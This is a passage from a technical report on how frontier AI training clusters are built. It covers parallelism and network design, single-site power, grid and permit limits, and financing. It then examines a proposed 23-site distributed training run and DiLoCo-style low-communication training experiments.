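# Building data centres for frontier AI training: linked sites, optical networks and financing

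## What a training cluster is, and why one site may not be enough

A training cluster is a large set of computer chips, joined by a fast network, on which a developer trains an AI model. The chips are accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Each generation of the most capable models has needed more FLOP, and therefore more chips and electricity. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have responded by using ever larger campuses and by linking separate sites with optical fibre so that the sites work on one model. They and their suppliers have also borrowed against future payments for computing.

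In mid-2024 the leading developers were racing to assemble 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in one cluster. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the critical IT power of such a cluster at about 150 megawatts. This is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling and losses. Each GPU draws 700 watts, the rest of its server adds about 575 watts per GPU, and storage, switches and optical parts add roughly another tenth. No single building then had room for a new installation of that size, so the cluster had to spread over a campus. Developers now plan campuses of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more. One gigawatt is the demand of about a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

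### One training step

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. In each step, the cluster processes a batch of text split into word fragments, called tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens for its V3 model. The model predicts each next token. The chips measure how wrong the predictions are, then compute the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each parameter increased slightly. An update then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the cluster moves on to the next batch.

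The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism. Each of K groups of chips holds a full copy of the parameters, w, and processes its own share of the batch. Group k arrives at its own gradient, g_k. If the shares are equal, the gradient for the whole batch is the average

g = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K) / K

and every group then applies the same update, w ← w − ηg, where η sets the size of the move. (Practical training methods rescale g first, but they combine the gradients in the same way.) All copies start equal and receive the same update, so they stay equal. Apart from rounding, the result matches what one enormous machine would have produced from the whole batch.

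The groups combine their gradients through an operation called all-reduce. Each group starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the sum of all the lists. Suppose four groups form a ring, and each divides its gradient into four pieces. At each step, every group passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After three steps, each group holds one finished quarter of the sum, and three more steps carry the finished quarters to every group. With K groups, each one sends 2(K−1)/K times the size of the gradient, which is 1.5 times for four groups and never more than twice. Adding groups therefore hardly raises the traffic per group, but it does increase the delay, because the pieces have further to travel.

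In ordinary synchronous training, no group can finish its step until the all-reduce is complete, so one slow link or broken chip holds up the whole cluster. These delays lower the cluster's goodput, which is the share of paid-for time spent on useful training steps. Engineers hide some of the communication time by sending the first parts of the gradient while the chips are still computing the rest.

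Data parallelism alone does not work when one copy of the model is too big for one chip. Patel and Nishball give the example of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, their figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. The parameters and the running records that training keeps for each one can take 10.8 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a single copy fills at least 135 of them before the model processes any text.

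Developers therefore split the model as well as the data. A model works in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Tensor parallelism divides every layer among several chips, commonly eight in 2024, which must merge their partial results several times within each layer, so it needs very high bandwidth and very short delays. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of whole layers, and each chip passes its result to the chip with the next block. The traffic is still heavy, but lighter than with tensor parallelism. Data parallelism creates the least traffic, because the groups of chips only add up their gradients once per step. Large runs combine all three, with tensor parallelism inside a server, pipeline parallelism between neighbouring servers, and data parallelism between larger sections of the cluster, called islands.

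### Three networks

Each kind of traffic has its own network. The reaches in this table come from Patel and Nishball and describe H100-era equipment. The fibre capacity comes from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

| Network | What it joins | Medium and reach | Bandwidth in each direction | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Chips within one or a few racks | Copper, under 3 metres | About 3,600 gigabits per second for each H100, over Nvidia's NVLink | Tensor parallelism |
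| Scale-out | Racks and buildings at one site | Multi-mode fibre to about 50 metres, single-mode fibre from 500 metres to 2 kilometres | 400 gigabits per second for each H100, often less between islands | Pipeline and data parallelism |
| Scale-across | Separate sites | Coherent optics, beyond 2 kilometres | About 51,000 gigabits per second for each pair of fibres, which the whole site shares | Data parallelism |

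Copper cables are used only within a rack or just outside it, because fast electrical signals fade after a few metres. Longer links need a transceiver at each end, a module that turns electrical signals into light and back. Engineers use copper where it reaches because it costs less, runs cooler and fails less often. Transceivers for longer distances cost much more. In 2024 a single-mode transceiver could cost 2.5 times as much as a multi-mode one, and a coherent transceiver, which encodes data in the phase as well as the strength of the light, cost more than ten times as much. One rack of Nvidia's later GB200 system joins 72 GPUs in a single scale-up network, but Epoch AI counts 28,800 gigabits per second leaving that rack, which is still 400 per GPU.

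Even inside a site, developers rarely pay for full network speed everywhere. Meta's clusters of up to 32,000 GPUs were divided into eight islands, and the network between islands was seven times slower than the network within them. The drop in speed between sites is far larger. At 400 gigabits per second each, 100,000 GPUs can send 40 million gigabits per second, and carrying all of that to another site would take about 780 fibre pairs.

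Training needs far less than that. The chips in one island first add up their gradients among themselves, so that each chip holds the island's total for one slice of the model. Only these totals travel to the other islands, and each island then shares the combined result among its chips. Traffic over the long link therefore depends on the size of the model and the number of steps, and hardly at all on the number of chips in each island. Distance also adds little delay, since light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres in fibre, while a step of a very large run can last several seconds.

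Informed writers disagree about whether this already allows training at a distance. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 survey by the data firm Cleanview, Thomas writes that training requires all the computing to be in one place. Epoch AI calls a similar view the conventional wisdom and rejects it. Thomas's statement is too strong, since OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. But neither company has published the distances, and linking two buildings a short drive apart is much easier than linking sites in different states.

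The following sections use the terms proposed in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). In distributed training, one organisation trains one model across several physically separate sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors lend machines over the internet and no single party owns them all. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect. Both draw on the same technical advances, but only distributed training bears on how the largest developers get round a shortage of power. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for what this report calls distributed training.

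### What limits a single site

Since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Construction has kept up so far, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Grid connections take much longer. In the United States, requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, and in northern Virginia, the densest data centre region in the country, the wait can reach seven years. If the trend held for 55 months, the record would rise about 45-fold.

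In Texas, requests to connect to the grid have far outgrown the system that handles them. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, had designed its process for 40 to 50 large projects and received 225 new requests in 2025. By August 2026 the queue stood at about 474 gigawatts, roughly 90% of it for data centres, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). Texas's record demand is 85.5 gigawatts, and S&P Global puts the demand of all US data centres on utilities in 2026 at 82.3 gigawatts. Most of the Texas queue must therefore be speculative projects or the same projects filed in several places. These requests still do harm, because the operator has to study a project before it can tell whether it is speculative or a duplicate.

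Politics can stop the process. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, called for a halt to new data centre connections until the state had answers about their use of energy, water and public money. ERCOT set itself a 10 December deadline for an audit, and told regulators that it would miss the April 2027 date for its study of the first group of projects. Seventeen large loads, with a combined planned peak of 6.6 gigawatts, had passed every stage except the final approval to switch on. State environmental regulators, who issue separate permits, were reviewing data centre applications again by mid-November, as Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Federal regulators, by contrast, are trying to make connection easier. On 18 June they issued six orders on how regional grid operators connect loads above 50 megawatts, which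 Wilson and Li (2026) describe in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*.

Even if the queue moved faster, physical limits would remain. The highest-capacity power line corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt or leave, and prefer smaller customers they could replace.

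Many developers have stopped waiting and are putting power plants on their own land. The industry calls this "behind the meter" because the plant is on the customer's side of the electricity meter. A site with no working grid connection is off-grid. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for AI sites, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter of 2026. They expect such plants to power about 3 gigawatts of US computing by the end of the year. Thomas finds 59 US data centres with plans for about 90 gigawatts of their own generation. About 2 gigawatts of that were running in mid-2026, and 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. Thomas estimates that 5 to 13 gigawatts will be running at the end of 2027, depending on delays.

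Off-grid AI data centres are now being built with more than a gigawatt of on-site power. When Epoch AI wrote about distributed training, it knew of no planned site with that much off-grid supply. In September 2026 OpenAI was about to start operating an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 gigawatts of IT capacity and more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. The engines total over 2.1 gigawatts, more than the IT capacity, because an off-grid site must also power its cooling and cover its own breakdowns.

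Permits are often an obstacle for these plants. Under US federal rules, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides goes through a full review, which can add years. Developers therefore consider permit rules when choosing a jurisdiction. Elon Musk's company xAI put its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and the power plant a short distance away in Mississippi, which let turbines run as temporary units for up to 12 months without an air permit. In New Jersey, the computing company Nebius has a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft in nine instalments. Seven of them depend on an on-site gas plant, and in mid-2026 Nebius was still struggling to get an air permit for the plant.

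Equipment and builders are also in short supply. An engineering director at the data centre developer Hut 8 told Construction Dive that switchgear, transformers and generators often take 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late. SemiAnalysis disputes the more pessimistic readings of such figures. Still, a developer that needs several gigawatts by a fixed date has good reason to look for them in several places. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites, though it expects companies to first fill the biggest single sites they can get.

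### Paying before demand is known

Companies pay for all of this long before a model brings in revenue. Capital spending is what a company pays for assets that last for years, such as buildings and chips. Free cash flow is the cash from its operations minus that spending. A company that takes in $100 billion from operations and spends $110 billion on data centres has a free cash flow of minus $10 billion, and must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

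A developer can also avoid paying the full price at the start by signing a lease or a purchase commitment. Under a lease, it makes regular payments to use another company's building or computers for a fixed term. A purchase commitment binds it to buy a set amount of something in the future, such as chips, electricity or cloud computing. Under either contract, the developer normally has to pay even if it turns out not to need what it ordered. The utility AEP Ohio, for instance, makes data centre operators pay for 12 years for at least 85% of the capacity they request, so an operator that requests 500 megawatts must pay for at least 425.

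The builder often borrows on the strength of such promises, through loans or bonds. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price. When investors grow nervous, the price falls and the yield rises, so the borrower has to offer a higher rate on its next bond. Rating agencies grade the risk of default. Bonds rated BBB− or better (Baa3 on Moody's scale) are investment grade, and many insurers and pension funds hold few bonds rated lower. Borrowers below that line pay higher interest and have fewer lenders to choose from.

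Lenders' caution is one reason why developers must commit so early. An off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing, and Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem in financing it. Lenders want a long contract with a solid customer before they lend. The customer wants a credible design and delivery date before it signs. The builder needs money for equipment deposits before it can offer a credible design or date, and delivery dates slip while it waits. Often the developer, or a large cloud company backing it, has to commit first.

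A developer has to order computing capacity before it knows how much it will need. Suppose its demand triples every year and it must order two years ahead. If it orders nine times what it needs today and growth slows to a doubling each year, it will be paying for more than twice what it can use. If it orders four times and demand keeps tripling, it will turn away more than half its customers. Anthropic has run short of capacity, which has meant usage limits and outages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more afraid of buying too much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* quotes him as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against that, and a large enough mistake would bankrupt the company.

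Whether the limits on single sites will hold back training depends on whether separate sites can train one model at an acceptable cost and whether anyone will pay for the sites.

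## Calculations of what a run spread over many sites would need

Epoch AI published the most detailed public design for a training run spread over many sites in October 2025. It picked 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of capacity idle for most of the year. The design puts a data centre beside each plant and connects them with a 4,800-kilometre loop of fibre. The spare capacity totals 10.03 gigawatts, so a 10-gigawatt run would need nearly all of it. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be available, and uses them only to show that power is available in medium-sized amounts.

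The design covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Epoch AI chose pre-training because it is the hardest stage to divide between sites. In practice, much of the computing would go to generating synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and both are easier to divide.

### From ten gigawatts to a model

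A rack of 72 GPUs draws 132 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 10% for other computing equipment and multiplies by 1.35 for cooling and losses, which gives 196 kilowatts per rack. Ten gigawatts can therefore run about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. Each rack can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects training to achieve 30% of that, as earlier large runs did. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

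51,000 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI rounds this to 5 × 10²⁸, about a hundred times its estimate for Grok 4, then the largest known run.

The model's size follows from two more assumptions: that it uses only one in 18 of its parameters for any given token, a design called mixture of experts, and that it trains on 500 tokens for each of these active parameters. A ratio of 20 or so would make the best use of training compute, but a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. With N active parameters, 6 × N × 500N = 4.8 × 10²⁸, so N is about 4 trillion. The run then uses 2,000 trillion tokens, and the whole model has 72 trillion parameters, each with a gradient that the network has to carry.

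### Critical batch size and the length of a step

Updates have to happen one after another because each gradient depends on the parameters from the previous update. If the total number of training tokens and the length of the run are fixed, the time per step depends only on the number of tokens per batch. Larger batches mean fewer, longer steps, so exchanging gradients takes up a smaller share of each step.

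Batches cannot grow without limit, however. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to move. While batches are small, doubling them improves the estimate so much that the model reaches the same quality in half as many steps. Once the estimate is already good, more tokens mostly repeat what the rest of the batch has shown. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with an equation that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2018:

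D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

Here D is the number of tokens needed to reach a given quality with batches of B tokens, D_min is the number needed with small batches, and B_crit is the critical batch size. A run at B_crit needs twice D_min. A run at ten times B_crit needs eleven times D_min but takes only 45% fewer steps than the run at B_crit.

Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. They found that B_crit grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, D, and does not depend on model size. Their formula is 0.0471 × D^0.462, counted in sequences of 2,048 tokens. For 2,000 trillion tokens it gives 552,000 sequences, or 1.13 billion tokens. Epoch AI uses 1.1 billion, which means the run needs about 1.8 million updates. If the run lasts 8.64 million seconds, each update can take 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wants exchanges between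 sites to lengthen the run by no more than 5%, so it allows about 250 milliseconds per exchange.

This is a long extrapolation, because the design uses about 3,600 times as many tokens as the largest training set in Bergsma and colleagues' experiments, which had 549 billion. Over that range, a change of 0.05 in the exponent changes the answer by half. Their formula also takes D_min as its input, not the number of tokens used. A run that trains on 2,000 trillion tokens at the critical batch size has a D_min of 1,000 trillion, so the formula gives a critical batch size of about 820 million tokens.

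Other studies support the general pattern. Bergsma and colleagues compare their results with those of Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, who used a different training set-up and found almost the same exponent, 0.47. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) confirms that the trade-off barely changes with model size but changes considerably with the number of tokens.

The equation is less certain. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, tested it under a now-common training schedule that keeps the size of the updates constant for most of the run. Small batches needed less data at first, as the equation predicts, but large batches needed less later. *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods* (2026) also concludes that large batches can use tokens efficiently if the other settings match. Both results favour the design,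 but the largest batch that Zhou and colleagues tried had 7.5 million tokens, about 1/150 of what Epoch AI's design needs.

### One exchange

In the ring exchange described earlier, each site sends almost twice the size of the gradient. Epoch AI sends half of this each way round the loop, so each direction of a link carries the gradient about once. Each of the 72 trillion values takes 16 bits, and Epoch AI gives every link 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second in each direction. Sending the data takes

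72 × 10¹² × 16 / (6 × 10¹⁵) = 0.192 seconds.

Partial sums travel half-way round the loop to meet, and the totals travel half-way round to return, so the signal covers one full circuit of 4,800 kilometres. At 5 microseconds per kilometre, this takes 24 milliseconds, which brings the exchange to 216 milliseconds, or 4.5% of a step. Switches at 23 sites add less than a millisecond. Epoch AI expects about one damaged packet per exchange, and resending it adds about another millisecond.

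A link of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The servers can supply that much data. The smallest site would have about 1,530 racks, with network ports totalling 44 petabits per second, and its two links need 12 petabits per second.

The 5% is also a worst case, because it allows for no overlap between computing and sending.

### What the network would cost

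Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion it would cost to build the data centres. The servers would cost about another $150 billion. The network estimate covers trenches, fibre and switches, but not long-distance transceivers. It also leaves out amplifiers, which Epoch AI guesses would add $500 to $1,000 per kilometre.

Each fibre pair carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, so 6 petabits per second takes about 120 pairs. Each channel needs a transceiver at both ends, so the network's 23 links need 120 × 64 × 2 × 23 = 353,280 transceivers. Cignal AI's *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025) forecast sales of just over 200,000 such modules for a little more than $1 billion, or roughly $5,000 each. That average covers two types of module. According to Cisco, 800ZR reaches up to 120 kilometres and 800G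 ZR+ more than 1,000, both with amplifiers. The average link is 209 kilometres long, so most would need ZR+, which probably costs more than the average.

Amplifiers are harder to price. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) say in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that long routes need them every 60 to 100 kilometres. With 120 fibre pairs and two directions, the route would need between 11,500 and 19,200 amplifiers. The table applies Epoch AI's guess to each fibre pair, which implies $15,000 to $50,000 per amplifier. Applied to the whole route, the guess would imply at most about $420 each, which is hard to believe.

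Epoch AI's switch count is also too low. It includes only enough ports to connect the fibre, which leaves none for the servers, so the number of switches has to double.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trenching | 4,800 km at $53,314 | $256 million |
| Fibre | 120 pairs at $57 per km | $33 million |
| Switches facing the fibre | 236 at each of 23 sites, $21,599 each | $117 million |
| *Epoch AI's total* | | *about $410 million* |
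| Long-distance transceivers | 353,280 at about $5,000 | $1,770 million |
| Amplifiers | 120 pairs at $500 to $1,000 per km | $290 to $580 million |
| Switches facing the servers | As many again | $117 million |
| **Corrected total** | | **$2.6 to $2.9 billion** |

The network costs six or seven times what Epoch AI estimated. That is about 3% of the construction cost, and slightly more than 1% of the combined cost of buildings and servers. The combined share would stay under 2% even if transceivers cost twice as much. Epoch AI's conclusion that the network is affordable therefore still holds, although its cost estimate is wrong.

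The correction does change what drives the cost. Most of it now rises in proportion to bandwidth, because on an average link in this design one fibre pair costs about $12,000 and the transceivers to use it cost about $640,000. Patel and colleagues argue that bandwidth is cheap once a trench exists, because laying 1,000 fibre pairs costs only slightly more than laying 200, but this applies only to the fibre.

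Transceivers may also be hard to get at any price. The design needs more of them than Cignal AI expected the whole world to buy in 2026. They would cost $1.8 billion, as much as network operators spent in all of 2025 on coherent modules bought directly from suppliers, according to Cignal AI's *Coherent Pluggable Revenue Approaches $2 Billion in 2025* (2026). Lightwave's *Keeping up with production in the face of an 800G ZR/ZR+ pluggable surge* describes a shortage of the lasers these modules need. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) reported that by June 2026 suppliers were rushing to fill orders from Meta and shortages were slowing the usual fall in optical component prices. But production is growing quickly, and Lightwave quotes a forecast of 145% growth a year, which would bring annual shipments to about 1.2 million by 2028, more than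 three times what the design needs.

### Which assumption breaks first

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the design, including the 2,000 trillion tokens and 100 days of computing.

| Change | Time per step | Time per exchange | Exchange as share of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 s | 216 ms | 4.5% |
| Loop of 11,000 km | 4.8 s | 247 ms | 5.2% |
| Twice as many parameters, same number active | 4.8 s | 408 ms | 8.6% |
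| Links of 1 petabit per second | 4.8 s | 1,176 ms | 25% |
| Batch of 820 million tokens | 3.5 s | 216 ms | 6.1% |
| Batch of 360 million tokens | 1.6 s | 216 ms | 14% |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 216 ms | 79% |

Distance matters least. An 11,000-kilometre loop joining all the main data centre regions of the United States would barely miss the target. A bigger model needs more bandwidth, which can be bought. Storing each gradient value in 32 bits instead of 16 has the same effect as doubling the number of parameters. Patel and colleagues thought one petabit per second between regions was reasonable in the near future, compared with five within a region.

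A run ten times larger on the same kind of hardware would have about 3.2 times as many parameters. It would also need more updates, leaving only 2.6 seconds per step. To stay within 5%, it would need about 35 petabits per second of bandwidth. Since bandwidth would grow sixfold while the project grew tenfold, the network's share of the cost would fall.

Of the assumptions, a change in batch size would be the first to make the 5% target unachievable. With a batch of 360 million tokens, which Zhang and colleagues' formula gives for a run that accepts 20% more data than the minimum, each link would need about 21 petabits per second. The smallest site would then need almost all its network ports for the two links. Below about 110 million tokens, the 24 milliseconds of travel time alone exceed 5% of a step, so adding bandwidth could not meet the target. The largest batch DeepSeek used for V3 was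 below this threshold.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024, calculated a looser limit, with batches of only 60 million tokens. Assuming that each exchange takes two trips round an 11,000-kilometre loop, or 110 milliseconds, it allowed 240 million updates in 300 days and a largest possible run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. But this leaves no time for computing between exchanges. If travel may take only 5% of each step, the number of updates falls twentyfold and the largest run falls to about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still three times the size of the 10-gigawatt design.

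A run can miss the 5% target and still finish sooner. According to Bergsma and colleagues' equation, a run at the critical batch size uses half its tokens to make up for the size of its batches. Reducing the batch size from 820 million tokens to 200 million would let it reach the same quality with about 1,250 trillion tokens instead of 2,000 trillion. Computing would take 62 days and the exchanges 16, for a total of 78 days, compared with 106 at the larger batch size. Tripling the bandwidth would cost roughly another $5 billion, about 2% of the whole project, and cut the time for exchanges from 16 days to about 6.

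By the same arithmetic, 5% understates the disadvantage of distance. A single campus could also use batches of 200 million tokens and would save the 16 days, so the penalty is nearer 25% before any overlap or extra bandwidth. This assumes that the campus could keep 3.7 million GPUs busy with about 54 tokens each per step, which is doubtful. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that moving data within and between chips starts to waste computing time in three-month runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP on H100-era equipment. Larger batches are one of their main remedies, and faster links between servers could raise the limit to about 10³⁰. Epoch AI's design, at five times the lower figure, assumes that this problem is solved within each site, but a single campus of the same size would face it too.

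In the worst case, the critical batch size stops growing. If it stayed at 63 million tokens, a run with the best choice of batch size would take about 180 days, or about 120 with three times the bandwidth. This would be a serious delay, but the run would still be possible. Methods that let sites exchange updates less often would reduce the delay, if they do not harm the model.

### Failures, permits and the case for one campus

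Epoch AI concedes that spreading a run over many sites has several disadvantages. Every link adds a point of failure, and saving the state of the run, scheduling the work and keeping the sites in step all become more complicated. A company would also have to deal with many permitting authorities and find skilled workers and materials in many places. Fibre itself is cheap, but the permits to lay it across state lines would be complex. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method designed for separate sites, while a new method that needs much more communication might work only on a campus.

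The 5% figure accounts for none of this. If each site and its link worked 99% of the time, failures were independent and any failure stopped the run, all 23 would be working together only 79% of the time. At 99.9%, this would rise to 98%. Engineers could reduce the lost time by continuing with 22 sites when one fails. The loop also helps, because one cut turns it into a chain that can still carry the exchange, though a second cut would split it. How well these measures work depends on software, which bandwidth calculations don't cover.

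Problems with chips can slow a training run more than the network does. Patel and colleagues describe a run at ByteDance in which a few chips gradually slowed down, and the cluster fell from 40% to 30% of its peak speed before engineers found and removed them. A single failed GPU can send a whole cluster back to its last saved state, and some chips produce wrong numbers without warning. Leading developers have each built their own software to cope with such faults but have largely stopped publishing their methods, so outsiders cannot estimate how much work it would take to extend that software to 23 sites. These faults also occur on a single campus, but across linked sites engineers must also tell a slow chip from a slow link hundreds of kilometres away.

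The power supply could also interrupt training, because the power plants in the design exist to meet peaks in demand and are idle for most of the year. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could take 76 gigawatts of new data centres if those centres cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. In a synchronous run, a site that slows down holds up the others unless the software quickly gives it a smaller part of each batch. Construction can cause delays too, since a run that needs all 23 sites cannot start until the last one is ready.

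For these reasons, Epoch AI predicts that companies will link many sites only for clusters above roughly 10 gigawatts, with each site supplying between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. It notes exceptions, such as Microsoft's plan to train across several regions well before any campus reaches that size. The 10-gigawatt design has about 7.4 gigawatts of IT power. At the ten-month doubling time that Epoch AI measured, the record for a single site would take about 29 months to grow from one gigawatt to 7.4 gigawatts.

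## Experiments with training that communicates less

Epoch AI's design needs links of 6 petabits per second because its sites exchange gradients after every step. In low-communication training, each site trains alone for many steps before the sites combine the changes they have made to the model. The best-known method is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Google has run most of the larger experiments and has found little or no loss of quality with up to eight groups of chips. Outside researchers working with smaller models have found larger losses.

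### One round of DiLoCo

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) divides the chips into K workers. Each worker is a group of chips, possibly a whole data centre, with its own full copy of the model. At the start of round t, all workers hold the same parameters, w(t−1). Worker k then takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others, and ends with parameters w_k(t). These inner steps use AdamW, the most common training method for language models.

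The workers then average the changes they have made:

Δ(t) = [(w(t−1) − w_1(t)) + … + (w(t−1) − w_K(t))] / K

The outer step treats this average as if it were a gradient:

v(t) = μ v(t−1) + Δ(t)

w(t) = w(t−1) − η [Δ(t) + μ v(t)]

Here v is a running total of past changes, the momentum coefficient μ (often 0.9) sets how slowly old changes fade from v, and η sets how far the model moves. Changes that point the same way in every round build up in v, while random ones largely cancel. Every worker starts the next round from w(t). With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new model is the average of the workers' models, but Douillard and colleagues got poor results without momentum.

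Each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism but happens only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. But the workers' models drift apart during the inner steps, so their average can be worse than the model they would have reached by combining gradients at every step.

The main experiment trained a 150-million-parameter model on eight workers, which exchanged updates every 500 steps. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and a batch eight times as large. Ordinary training with small batches and eight times as many steps did best, at 14.72, but took eight times as long. The comparison may favour DiLoCo, because the team tuned its outer step and left the other training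 settings unchanged, even for the larger batch. All these runs started from a model that had already completed 24,000 steps of ordinary training, though starting from scratch made little difference.

### Smaller and steadier exchanges

The original method still needs a fast link, because the whole model has to cross it at the end of each round while the chips wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, split the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchange them at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, the workers send one at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on. They keep training while a fragment travels, and merge the result into their own copy when it arrives. They send each value in 4 bits instead of 32, but still add the values up at full precision.

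The team used Streaming DiLoCo to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, with two workers and H = 100. Its loss, the average error in predicting the next token, was 2.45, the same as with ordinary training. The workers exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 in ordinary training. Streaming DiLoCo did slightly better on two of three benchmarks and worse on the third, a set of school science questions (41.9% against 44.2%). In a smaller test, delaying updates by ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.

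The paper also estimates that a model with 100 billion parameters could keep its chips computing 95% of the time over a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, compared with about 300 for ordinary training. The estimate comes from a timing simulation, and the largest model the team trained had 4 billion parameters.

### Does the loss of quality shrink as models grow?

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of nine sizes with exchanges every 30 steps. They tuned the settings for models up to 2.4 billion parameters and used the trends to choose settings for the two largest. The table gives DiLoCo's loss minus that of ordinary data parallelism, so a negative number means DiLoCo did better.

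| Parameters | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

DiLoCo beats ordinary training even with one worker, when there are no updates to exchange. The outer step is therefore useful in itself, and a single campus could use it too. The effect of splitting a run is the difference from the one-worker column. At 10 billion parameters, using two workers doesn't raise the loss, and using four raises it by about 0.5%. In Charles and colleagues' formula for ordinary training, loss is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.0953, and compute rises with the square of the number of parameters. A 0.5% higher loss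 is therefore equivalent to wasting about a tenth of the compute.

Penalties this small would hardly matter to a developer short of power, but extrapolating them to more workers is risky. Charles and colleagues fitted loss as 18.129 × N^−0.0953 for ordinary training and 19.762 × N^−0.0992 for four workers, where N is the number of parameters. The two curves cross at about 4 billion parameters, and at 10 billion the predicted loss is about 0.35% lower with four workers than with ordinary training. In the actual run, it was 0.29% higher. The same kind of fit for two workers correctly predicted a loss about 0.2% lower than with ordinary training.

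The study also found that the best batch size grows by about 27% each time the number of workers doubles. This gives some support to the weakest assumption in Epoch AI's design, that batches could grow to about a billion tokens.

### Letting each site run at its own speed

In all these versions the workers stay in step, so one slow or broken site holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method that removes this dependence. Its workers, called learners, train continuously and never wait for one another. A central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared copy of the model and carries out the outer step. In the experiments it handled one of 24 fragments at every step, so it returned to each fragment every 24 steps.

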